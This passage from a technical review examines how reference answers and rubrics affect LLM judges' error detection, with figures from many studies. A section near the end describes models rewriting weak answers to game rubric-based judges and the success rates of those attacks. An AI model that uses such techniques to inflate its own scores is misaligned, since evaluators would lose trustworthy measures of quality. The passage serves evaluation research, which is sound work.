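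With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more closely than the larger GPT-4o did without them on the same answers. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore improve grading more by paying experts for references than by paying for a larger judge. However, all of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. A current model could probably answer more of the finance questions without a reference, so references would help it less.

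### When the judge writes its own reference

Writing a reference for every question is expensive, so developers often have the judge write one. In the pairwise task, self-written references helped all five judges on questions they could answer but none of them on questions they couldn't, where GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

The model needs one more term to describe this. The judge's reference is right with probability *k*, and it then detects errors at the comparison rate *c*. The rest of the time the reference is wrong and the judge detects errors at some lower rate *d*, so

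detection with the judge's own reference = *k*·*c* + (1 − *k*)·*d*.

This is better than having no reference only if the gain on solved questions, *k*·(*c* − *a*), exceeds the loss on unsolved ones, (1 − *k*)·(*g* − *d*). Judging by the kappas, GPT-4o gains 0.08 on solved questions and loses 0.14 on unsolved ones, so it would break even if it could solve about 64% of the questions. People judged its answers correct on 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench ones, only slightly above that point. The calculation is rough because the kappas for the unsolved questions have margins of about 0.09 either way.

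When the judges graded one answer at a time, the results were less consistent. A self-written reference lowered Llama 3.3 70B's kappa from 0.61 to 0.54 on questions the model could answer, but raised it from 0.13 to 0.23 on those it could not.

A self-written reference is particularly risky when a model grades its own answers. If the model makes the same mistake in the answer and the reference, the two agree and the judge is less likely to catch it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The gap was especially large when the judge had its own reference or none, and a human reference narrowed it.

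*JudgeBench* (2024) also tested a GPT-4o judge that wrote its own reference before comparing two answers. It chose correctly 56.57% of the time, not far above chance. The judge wrote the reference and analysed the answers in response to a single prompt, so it could already see the answers when it wrote the reference. This setup is closer to Zheng's solve-first prompt than to the separately written references, and the judge could copy mistakes from the answers in the same way.

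Even a separately written reference needs checking. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 of the 40 in their sample had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning. They also gave judges GPT-4o's own answers as references, using only those that people had confirmed were correct. On these questions, kappa averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. The researchers therefore suggest that developers can have a model write the references as long as a person verifies them, which is cheaper than having experts write every answer.

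### The comparison itself can go wrong

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how references affect judging on a larger set of maths, logic and general reasoning questions. They collected answers from 22 models, had at least two people check each one, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each of 1,000 questions. The judges had to say whether a single answer was correct, with or without the reference. As in the finance study, the errors were natural rather than injected.

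Half of the answers are wrong, so net detection in percentage points is twice the accuracy, minus 100. The last column converts the paper's accuracy figures this way.

| Judge | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with a reference | Gain in net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80% | 94% | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 96% | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 92% | 35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62% | 81% | 38 |
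| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 83% | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 61% | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45% | 44% | −1 |

The Qwen3 results roughly fit the explanation that judges solve a problem and then compare answers. The largest model gained least from a reference, probably because it could solve more of the problems itself. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was slightly more accurate with a reference than Qwen3-235B was without one, though Qwen3-235B has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Krumdick and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o.

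The small Llama models do not fit this pattern. They had the most to gain from seeing the reference answer but gained little or nothing, because a judge also has to be good enough at comparing answers. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than guessing both with and without the reference answer, perhaps because many of its replies contained no usable verdict.

Comparing an answer with a reference is hard when a correct answer looks different from it. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order, although the order rarely matters. Judges also raised false alarms by rejecting algebraic expressions that were equivalent to the reference but not simplified, much like a judge that penalises a paraphrase. GPT-4o's accuracy with a reference was 93% overall but only 78% when the answer was an equation.

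Judges can also miss a disagreement with the reference, so a correct reference doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 answers from cases on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these answers, 709 were wrong, which the researchers attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. With the reference in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 72.6% on this set, compared with 70.9% for a judge that rejected every answer. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%. These scores don't describe typical performance because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

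For some questions, a program can compare the answer with the reference instead of a model. In *VerifyBench*, a program called math-verify was right on 86% of numerical answers but only 52% of answers in words, while the model Qwen3-32B was right on 98% and 93% respectively. Programs work better when the answer format is simple and predictable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the most precise check was a program that compared answers with the answer key of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

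### For facts, background knowledge is not quite enough

Answering a factual question depends mostly on recall. A judge that can't recall a date can't derive it by reasoning for longer, so *g* is likely to be low. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), which studied free-form question answering, reports that models given the reference could accurately grade answers even to questions they had answered incorrectly.

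A developer could instead give the judge background material that contains the relevant facts and let it work out the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared these options on 500 pairs. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on wrong answers and on right ones, which converts to net detection in the same way as the *VerifyBench* figures.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Net detection |
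|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 29 |
| Background knowledge | 0.852 | 70 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 84 |

Background knowledge alone improved the judge's performance a lot, so a lack of facts caused much of its difficulty. Compared with knowledge alone, balanced accuracy was 0.067 higher (about 13 points of net detection) when the judge had the reference instead, and 0.051 higher (about 10 points) when it had both. Part of the reference's advantage is an artefact of the test. The paper points out that correct answers in this test repeat the reference, which makes it easy for the judge to avoid false alarms. With the reference alone, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers, and the balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 88% of the wrong ones.

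Judges that lack the facts seem more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) examine this problem in three languages, checking first what the judge knows about the task and then how the presence and position of a reference affect its grading. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* suggests that judges are generous because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with. In terms of the model, *g* is low because the judge gives answers it can't check the benefit of the doubt.

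### Where a reference adds little

When the judge can already solve nearly every item, the gain from a reference shrinks to *c* − *a*. Today's strongest models can easily solve the kind of maths that misled GPT-4 in 2023, so a reference would probably add much less on those ten questions now. But developers tend to replace tests that have become too easy, and the judge may again fail to solve the new problems by itself.

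The benefit of a reference answer is less obvious for proofs. The question already contains the statement to prove, so the reference only adds one way of proving it. A sound proof may take another route and share almost nothing with the reference, while a flawed one may follow it closely except for a single unjustified step. Yan and colleagues excluded proof questions from *VerifyBench*, so the large gains measured on it may not apply to proofs. Graders of proofs often also have a marking scheme that lists which steps earn marks, and this works more like a rubric than a reference answer. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to grade the same proofs with both the reference and the marking scheme, with each alone, and with neither.

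The same difficulty is greater in open-ended tasks, where many different answers are good. A correct summary can leave out details that the reference includes, or include details that the reference leaves out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested judges on 310 summaries and found signs that a reference led them to flag more correct sentences as errors. The evidence is weak, since the increase was not significant under the more generous of two scoring methods (p = 0.133) and only just significant under the stricter one (p = 0.047). The paper still concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers.

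Other researchers are trying to make references useful for such tasks. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the reference to each response, so that the judge doesn't penalise a good answer for differing in wording and choices from an unrelated one. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) examines whether judges with references can act as "soft verifiers" when training models on tasks that no program can check. Such a judge could help with training even if it caught no more errors than a judge without references, because training also benefits when the judge ranks sound answers by quality.

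## What happens when the reference answer is wrong?

A wrong reference answer mainly causes judges to reject correct answers. It can also cause them to miss an error, but only if the answer being judged contains the same error as the reference. The frequency of both problems depends on how often the judge follows the reference instead of overruling it, which varies widely between models.

One question in MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula is

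area = ½ · |*x*₁(*y*₂ − *y*₃) + *x*₂(*y*₃ − *y*₁) + *x*₃(*y*₁ − *y*₂)|.

The first term is 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, the second is −1 × (3 − 0) = −3, and the third is 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4, which wrote MT-Bench's reference answer to this question, set up the same sum but gave the second term as +3. The terms cancelled, so it concluded that the area was 0 and the three points lay on one line.

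| Answer | Judge follows the reference | Judge overrules the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 3, which is correct | Rejects it (false alarm) | Accepts it |
| 0, the same error as in the reference | Accepts it (missed error) | Rejects it |
| 6, from forgetting to halve the sum | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The right-hand column assumes that the judge calculates the area correctly. If it gets the area wrong and overrules a correct reference, it will reject correct answers and accept any that make the same mistake.

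The middle column shows anchoring on the reference, which means letting agreement with the reference stand in for correctness. This shortcut does no harm when the reference is right and complete. When the reference is wrong, suppose that a share *q* of the wrong answers contain the same error as the reference. A judge that always follows the reference then penalises 1 − *q* of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones, so

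net detection = (1 − *q*) − 1 = −*q*.

At best this is zero. If a share *w* of all references are wrong and the judge makes no other mistakes, its net detection over the whole test is 1 − *w*(1 + *q*).

In a test with injected errors, the researcher is unlikely to plant the same mistake that a wrong reference answer contains. A judge given that reference therefore gives low marks to both the clean answer and the flawed one. The judge seems to catch every error if any score below full marks counts as a detection, but seems to miss them if the flawed answer has to score lower than the clean one.

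### How common are wrong references?

Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of 40 MT-Bench references, which is 37.5%, although the paper gives the figure as 35%. MT-Bench gives judges a reference by default on these maths and reasoning questions, so a judge that followed all 40 could reject correct answers to as many as 15 of them. The number may be lower, since some of the faulty references may have reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

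These false alarms affect the best models most. A model that gets the triangle right loses marks, while one that makes the same mistake as GPT-4 keeps them. Even a small share of wrong references matters once models rarely make mistakes. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and a model answers 95% of questions correctly, whether or not the reference is right. A judge that follows the references rejects 4.75% of answers because only the reference is wrong, 4.75% because only the answer is wrong, and at most another 0.25% because both are wrong in different ways. Nearly half of the rejected answers are therefore correct.

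A reference can also be true but incomplete, for instance when it gives only one of a person's two accepted names. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined this with ordinary answers to open-ended questions, not injected errors. Judges that relied on the references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. Agreement with a reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but disagreement was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

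### Wrong references to finance and maths questions

Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave judges wrong references. People edited the correct references, keeping the style but introducing a false statement or a reasoning error that changed the final answer. The graded answers, with their natural errors, stayed the same. The table shows the result beside the kappas given earlier for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

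| Reference | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The wrong references rarely led judges to accept wrong answers. Most of the harm came from judges rejecting correct answers, as expected from the case table when few answers share the reference's mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) gives the same explanation for why judges do worse when they use their own wrong answer as the reference.

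A reference from another question did not cause this damage, presumably because a judge can see that an explanation of lease accounting is irrelevant to a question about a triangle. An incorrect reference answer to the same question is more harmful because it looks relevant.

Wrong references misled judges even on questions they could answer themselves. The paper splits the results into "right" and "wrong", which appears to mean whether the judge itself had answered the question correctly. When it had, kappa fell from 0.56 with no reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. When it hadn't, kappa was already low without a reference, at 0.22, and was 0.24 with a wrong one. A few judges noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway, but this was uncommon.

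### Judges that ignore the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite problem. They took short factual questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. For random swaps, they used the answer to another question, matched only by type, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable falsehood, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. They kept a plausible swap only if none of their thirteen judges accepted it as true.

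GPT-4o then wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one stating the original fact and the other the false replacement. The errors in the false answers were therefore injected, but each matches the error in the swapped reference. The judges graded both answers against both references, and the researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the reference, even when the reference was false.

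On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. (The paper's more detailed breakdown implies 97% rather than 98.5%.) GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The next table shows how the judges graded each answer when the SciQ reference was false.

| Judge | Random swap: rejects the true answer | Random swap: rejects the false answer | Plausible swap: rejects the true answer | Plausible swap: rejects the false answer |
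|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 94% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84% | 85% | 63% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 75% | 6% | 94% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 24% | 7% | 78% | 4% |

A judge that always followed the wrong reference would reject every true answer and no false ones, and GPT-5 came close to this. With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do. Measured against the truth, GPT-4o's net detection was 0.5 points, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling which answer was right.

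Accuracy fell less with plausible swaps because judges accepted more of the false answers that matched them. GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ with plausible swaps and 49 with random ones. In this study, a smaller loss only means that the judge followed the false reference more closely.

The "thinking" models in the table are versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before they answer. This reasoning reduced the 30B model's loss on SciQ's random swaps from 49 points to 14, but the 4B model's only from 44 to 40. Unlike GPT-4o, the 4B thinking model failed by accepting most of the true answers and most of the false ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following a reference, and among the Qwen models without thinking, the larger ones sometimes did worse. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so not all strong judges have this problem.

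Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. Its loss on SciQ's random swaps fell from 48.7 points to 34.1 when the prompt told it to rely solely on the reference. Adding examples of correctly graded swaps barely changed the loss, at 49.2 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised it to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts gave 65.4. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8, and the majority vote reduced it to 11.8.

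To see why reasoning could do harm, the researchers read 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o graded as intended without reasoning, but not when it had to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its reasoning. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference answer had been swapped to Bing Russell. GPT-4o labeled the reference incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and rejected the answer that matched the reference.

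### Does strength of belief explain the difference?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from how they score verdicts. Krumdick and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it matched the truth, while Lee and colleagues counted it as right if it matched the reference, so they marked GPT-4o wrong for refusing to accept Bing Russell.

The studies agree that judges usually reject a correct answer when a relevant-looking reference contradicts it, but they differ on false answers that match the reference. Such answers make up half of the swapped-reference test. They were probably rare in the finance study, because a model would have had to make the same mistake that an editor had put into the reference.

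It remains to explain why the same judge accepts some of these matching false answers and rejects others. A likely reason is how firmly the judge's own knowledge contradicts the reference. Lee and colleagues found three patterns that fit:

- When they used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, its accuracy hardly fell.
- Accuracy fell further when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.
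- Accuracy fell least on questions about facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

The finance questions also fit this explanation if "belief" means an answer the model recalls immediately. A judge has probably memorised that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but it has not memorised that Abigail's lease expense is $7,875. A reference with full working gives the judge a number before it has calculated its own. This would also explain why judges followed wrong references even on finance questions they could solve.

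This is an inference, because neither study compared the two kinds of question under the same conditions. The references also differed in length, and an absurd reference may be easier to reject regardless of how confident the judge is in the right answer. To test this directly, researchers could ask each judge the same question many times without a reference, use the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence, and then vary how plausible the false reference is.

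Scientific knowledge can't explain the differences between judges. GPT-5 is presumably at least as accurate on the science as GPT-4o, yet it accepted 99% of the false answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. It seems to treat the reference as an instruction. Developers want this when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, but it also means that an error in the reference, such as the one in the triangle answer, would lead to wrong grades.

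### Can a correct reference mislead a judge?

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found that two strong judges graded less accurately, by the paper's measure, when they had a correct reference. The task was tool-calling, in which a model fulfils a request by choosing software functions and running them in a suitable order. The reference was a correct sequence of calls. Judges scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scored the same aspects by comparing the model's calls with the correct sequence. The errors were the models' own, not injected.

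Alignment, the paper's measure of agreement between judge and program, is 100% when their scores are identical. The reference lowered alignment by an average of 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, but the paper's figures imply that it raised alignment by about 3.5 points for the smaller QwQ-32B. When Gemini graded the weakest model, the reference lowered alignment from 86.6% to 81.1% on easy requests but raised it from 70.8% to 73.4% on hard ones. This fits the earlier finding that a reference helps most when the judge can't find the answer by itself.

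Verma and colleagues suggest that the two judges anchored on the order of the calls and penalised sequences that differed from the reference but worked just as well, which would be false alarms. However, the program penalises reordering too. If the reference is A, B, C and the model calls A, C, B, the program gives one third for order, so a judge that gives 0 is closer to the program than one that gives 1. Deductions for harmless reordering should therefore usually raise a judge's alignment with the program.

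Stricter grading could also explain part of the loss. The prompt without a reference told judges to give full marks by default, which works well when most of the calls are correct. The alignment figures don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the reference made either judge worse at noticing errors.

The researchers also gave two judges the reference from a different task. The table shows alignment on calls by Llama 3.3 70B.

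| Judge and difficulty | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The presence of a reference seems to have affected Gemini's grading more than the reference's content did. A judge that really compared the calls with another task's reference would reject nearly all of them, because the tools would be different, and its alignment would collapse. Gemini's alignment hardly changed, so its results don't support Verma and colleagues' interpretation of them as proof of pure anchoring. QwQ-32B mostly ignored the wrong reference, much as the finance judges ignored unrelated ones. Small differences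 here deserve little weight, because the paper's main results give different figures for some of the same conditions, such as 82.2% for Gemini with the correct reference on hard requests.

### The score attached to a reference

Some prompts show the judge an example answer together with the score it deserves. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that score affects the grades of other answers. For each question, the researchers had one model write answers that deserved 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 5, and a second model check that each answer fitted its score. They added the existing full-mark references and gave five judges one reference at a time. The test answers contained no injected errors, and accuracy was measured as correlation with human scores.

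When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give other answers a similar score. This could easily hide an injected error. For example, if a reference marked 3 lowers the scores of both a clean answer worth 5 and a flawed one worth 4 to 3, the error no longer affects the score. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reference's score from that of its mediocre text, because the two always changed together.

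Full-mark references gave the highest accuracy, even though adding one to the prompt changed GPT-4o's score on about 46% of answers. Reordering the rubric changed at most a quarter of its scores. A change in score is therefore not harmful by itself. The effect of a scored example is also distinct from the one described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), where most judges gave lower scores after seeing a low score supposedly from an earlier evaluation.

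### Checking references, adding more and allowing disputes

Verifying the references has the best evidence behind it. The kappas from the finance study give a rough idea of how many wrong references a developer can tolerate. If kappa averaged linearly, which is only approximately true, a set of human-written references with a share *w* of wrong ones would give

kappa = 0.69 − *w* · (0.69 − 0.21),

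which falls to the no-reference level of 0.46 at *w* = 48%. For model-written references, which gave a kappa of 0.61 when people had confirmed that they were correct, the break-even point is about 38%. This is almost exactly the share of MT-Bench references that were wrong or inconsistent. The match is partly luck, since each kappa has a margin of 0.06 to 0.08, but it suggests that unchecked references of that quality may add nothing on average.

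People can check some references more closely than others, starting with those that disagree with model answers, particularly where several strong models give the same answer. In a test with injected errors, the reference may also be wrong if the judge rejects a clean answer that people have verified.

Several references per question would help most when a question has more than one acceptable answer. None of these studies tested this as a remedy for wrong references, but a simple calculation illustrates the likely trade-off. Suppose each of three references is wrong 10% of the time, independently, and a given wrong answer shares a wrong reference's error 20% of the time. If the judge accepts any answer that matches at least one reference, it rejects a correct answer only when all three are wrong, so false alarms fall from 10% with one reference to 0.1% with three. Missed errors, however,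 rise from 2% to about 6%. References from a single model would do worse, because they are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Letting the judge dispute the reference is harder to recommend. GPT-4o already overrules some references unprompted, but mostly absurd ones that a person would also spot at a glance. When the false reference was plausible, it rejected 94% of true answers and accepted about 60% of false ones. A judge allowed to overrule references could also overrule correct ones. GPT-4o needed the reference most on finance questions it couldn't answer, where it also had the least basis for disputing it. A safer design would let the judge report a suspected mistake to a person without changing the grade, though none of these studies tried it.

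Independent evidence gives judges a more promising basis for disputing a reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* looked at 26 answers that people considered correct but the reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. The paper recommends accepting an answer that matches the reference and looking up facts when the references don't settle whether an answer is correct. This would correct many false rejections, but an answer that shares the reference's error would still pass.

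## Do rubrics make a judge overlook errors that no criterion mentions?

A rubric tells the judge what to look for, so whoever writes it has to anticipate the errors. When the score depends only on the listed criteria, an error that none of them mentions can't lower it, however carefully the judge reads. Some researchers also think that a list of criteria makes a judge pay less attention to everything else. If so, a judge with a rubric would overlook unlisted errors even when it is free to give any score. The evidence for this effect on attention is weak.

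### Coverage sets a ceiling on detection

Suppose the judge gives each of *n* criteria a mark *m* between 0 and 1, and the rubric gives each criterion a weight *w*. Then

score = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ,

and an error affects the score only if it changes at least one mark. Mira's flawed answer gets a yes to all three checklist questions, so it scores the same as the clean one, even if the judge knows that £36 is wrong.

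Let *C* be the rubric's coverage, the share of possible errors that at least one criterion addresses. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on those errors, meaning how often it deducts marks for them. If it deducts nothing for the rest,

detection rate = *C* · *a*.

If the criteria cover 60% of errors and the judge applies them with 80% accuracy, it detects at most 48% of errors (0.6 × 0.8). Applying every criterion perfectly would raise that limit only to 60%. The judge may detect fewer, because rounding the total score can hide a small deduction.

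Judges don't always keep to the criteria, however. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that explained GitHub's filters for code matching public sources. Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require. Some accidental penalties like this will fall on answers with unlisted errors. If they do so at a rate *b*, then

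detection rate = *C* · *a* + (1 − *C*) · *b*.

If the judge penalises harmless changes at the same rate, *b* is also the false-alarm rate, and net detection is *C* · (*a* − *b*). In the example, increasing *b* from 0 to 0.1 raises the detection rate from 48% to 52% but lowers net detection from 48 points to 42.

If researchers test a rubric by injecting errors and write its criteria with those errors in mind, the criteria will cover nearly all of them. The test will then overstate how well the rubric would work on errors that nobody predicted.

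### How much do generated rubrics leave out?

A missing criterion is hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a Total column added to a sales spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. An attempt that calculates the totals with formulas gets the same score as one that pastes them in as fixed numbers, even though the fixed numbers will be wrong as soon as someone edits the sales figures.

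*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured how many of the necessary criteria a model leaves out. The tasks came from due diligence, the examination of a company's documents before a deal. Experts wrote 58 to 73 criteria for each of four test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol saw the instructions and the documents but not the experts' criteria.

| How the rubric was made | Share of expert criteria covered | Detection limit at 80% accuracy |
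|---|---|---|
| One request to GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 63% |
| Five search procedures, all criteria kept | 88% | 70% |
| Five search procedures, best 60 chosen without the expert rubric | 35% | 28% |
| Five search procedures, best 60 chosen using the expert rubric | 88% | 70% |

The search procedures covered more because each searched the documents in a different way, such as going through contract provisions or following a name from one document to another. Generating more criteria with the same procedures raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the resulting lists had 336 to 478 criteria per task, too many for most uses. When the researchers cut each list to 60 criteria without consulting the expert rubric, coverage fell to 35%. Sixty well-chosen criteria could have covered 88%, and the researchers call this difference the coverage selection gap.

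The ranking method explains much of the gap. It favoured criteria that resembled others on the list, so it tended to select several versions of the same requirement and drop the unusual ones. The 78% is a better guide than the 35% to what an ordinary generated rubric covers, because the 35% reflects a poor way of shortening a list. The 78% is an average, and the lowest figure was 66%, on the governance task.

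Both figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions. Matching the experts' criteria doesn't quite amount to covering possible errors, since the experts may have left some errors out, and some kinds of error are much more common than others.

### What the CARMO theorem proves

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no finite set of criteria works for every possible definition of quality. They treat each criterion *c* as a number attached to every pair of question and answer, and true quality *R* as another such number. For any criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, they show that there is some *R* for which

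min E[(*R* − *α*₁*c*₁ − … − *α*ₙ*c*ₙ − *β*)²] = Var(*R*).

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any weighting of the criteria can achieve, and the right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always predicting average quality. The proof constructs an *R* that is uncorrelated with every criterion, which is possible if answers can vary in enough ways.

For example, suppose a rubric scores length and formality, and answers are split equally among long formal, long casual, short formal and short casual. If users want either long formal answers or short casual ones, neither length nor formality alone predicts quality, and no weighting of the two scores does either. Checking whether the two scores match would predict it perfectly, so the theorem limits only weighted sums of criteria and not other ways a judge could combine them.

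We can infer little about ordinary rubrics from the theorem, because its definition of quality is chosen after the criteria in order to defeat them, whereas people choose criteria with some idea of quality in mind. Gupta and colleagues say they want to explain how fixed criteria can fail, not to dispute how well they perform in practice. In their survey, Chen and colleagues go further and claim that a fixed rubric's chance of matching true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, but the theorem contains no such probability. The theorem also applies to criteria written for a single question, because that list is finite too.

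### Does a rubric narrow the judge's attention?

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for the idea that rubrics make judges neglect what the rubrics don't list. The paper calls this criteria loophole bias, while Chen's survey calls it criteria gap bias. *Curse of Knowledge* also describes criteria entanglement, in which a judge gives similar marks on every criterion even when an answer is weaker on some.

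The researchers took 1,056 pairs of better and worse answers from an existing test set and had a model write a rubric for each pair. The rubrics covered broad qualities. For instance, the one for open questions gave 45% of the weight to factual accuracy and the rest to completeness, clarity, style and originality. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the worse answer to score higher on the rubric while keeping its faults. It could add trivial facts, filler, academic synonyms and words such as "furthermore".

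Six judges scored each answer separately, with and without the rubric. A judge was right if it scored the better answer more than half a point higher, and scores closer than that counted as a tie. The table shows how adding the rubric changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Judge | Original pairs | Pairs with the worse answer polished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.25 | −0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.54 | −0.88 |
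| GPT-4o-mini | +3.28 | −0.11 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | +1.68 | −2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +0.40 | −2.21 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +0.57 | −0.14 |

On average, the rubric raised accuracy by one point on the original pairs and lowered it by one point on the polished ones. Chen's survey claims more broadly that rubrics help on standard items and hurt on adversarial ones. That claim seems to be based on this study, since the survey discusses the study in the same paragraph and the results have the same pattern. But the study's effects are small, and its adversarial items are answers that a model tailored to the rubric. Polishing also lowered judges' accuracy when they had no rubric, from 67.5% to 63.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

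Li and colleagues report that reasoning models are more vulnerable, citing a loss of 3.35 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.27 for DeepSeek-V3. These figures average the rubric test with a similar test that used reference answers. In the rubric test alone, the losses were 2.21 and 0.88 points. QwQ-32B also lost more than its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B, but o4-mini lost almost nothing. Even on the polished pairs, DeepSeek-R1 with a rubric was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 without one.

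In a second experiment, DeepSeek-R1 altered stories and role-play dialogues to exploit human-written rubrics. An attack succeeded if it raised the score by a set amount, and the baseline was how often scores rose that much without an attack. In creative writing, the attacks succeeded 8 to 12 percentage points more often than the baseline for all five judges tested, with no clear difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In role-play, they had almost no effect on the three non-reasoning models, but the rate was above the baseline by 15 points for QwQ-32B and 12 points for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models.

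The entanglement attacks had larger effects in creative writing, 14 to 26 points above the baseline. These effects are harder to interpret because, at least in role-play, the attacking model was told to remove contradictions and repetition, and an answer improved in this way deserves a higher score. The second experiment also had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show how much of either effect the rubric caused.

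The researchers did not plant an error that the rubric failed to mention in either experiment. They made weak answers look better on the listed criteria, and the judges sometimes rated them as better. This is evidence that a rubric can be gamed, but not that it makes judges overlook other errors.

When judges checked role-play dialogues against every dimension of a rubric at once, they never found more than about 15 faults, even in dialogues with as many as 20. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, though the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A long list of criteria might therefore use up attention that the judge would otherwise give to unlisted errors, but this evidence is indirect because every fault in the test matched a criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related effect,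 in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt.

The wording of the prompt can also make a judge disregard unlisted errors. The standard prompt for Prometheus, a family of grading models that includes one of FBI's judges, instructs the judge to assess an answer strictly by the rubric and not in general. A judge that ignores an unlisted error under this prompt is following its instructions, so we can't tell whether it noticed the error.

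### A judge that noticed unlisted errors

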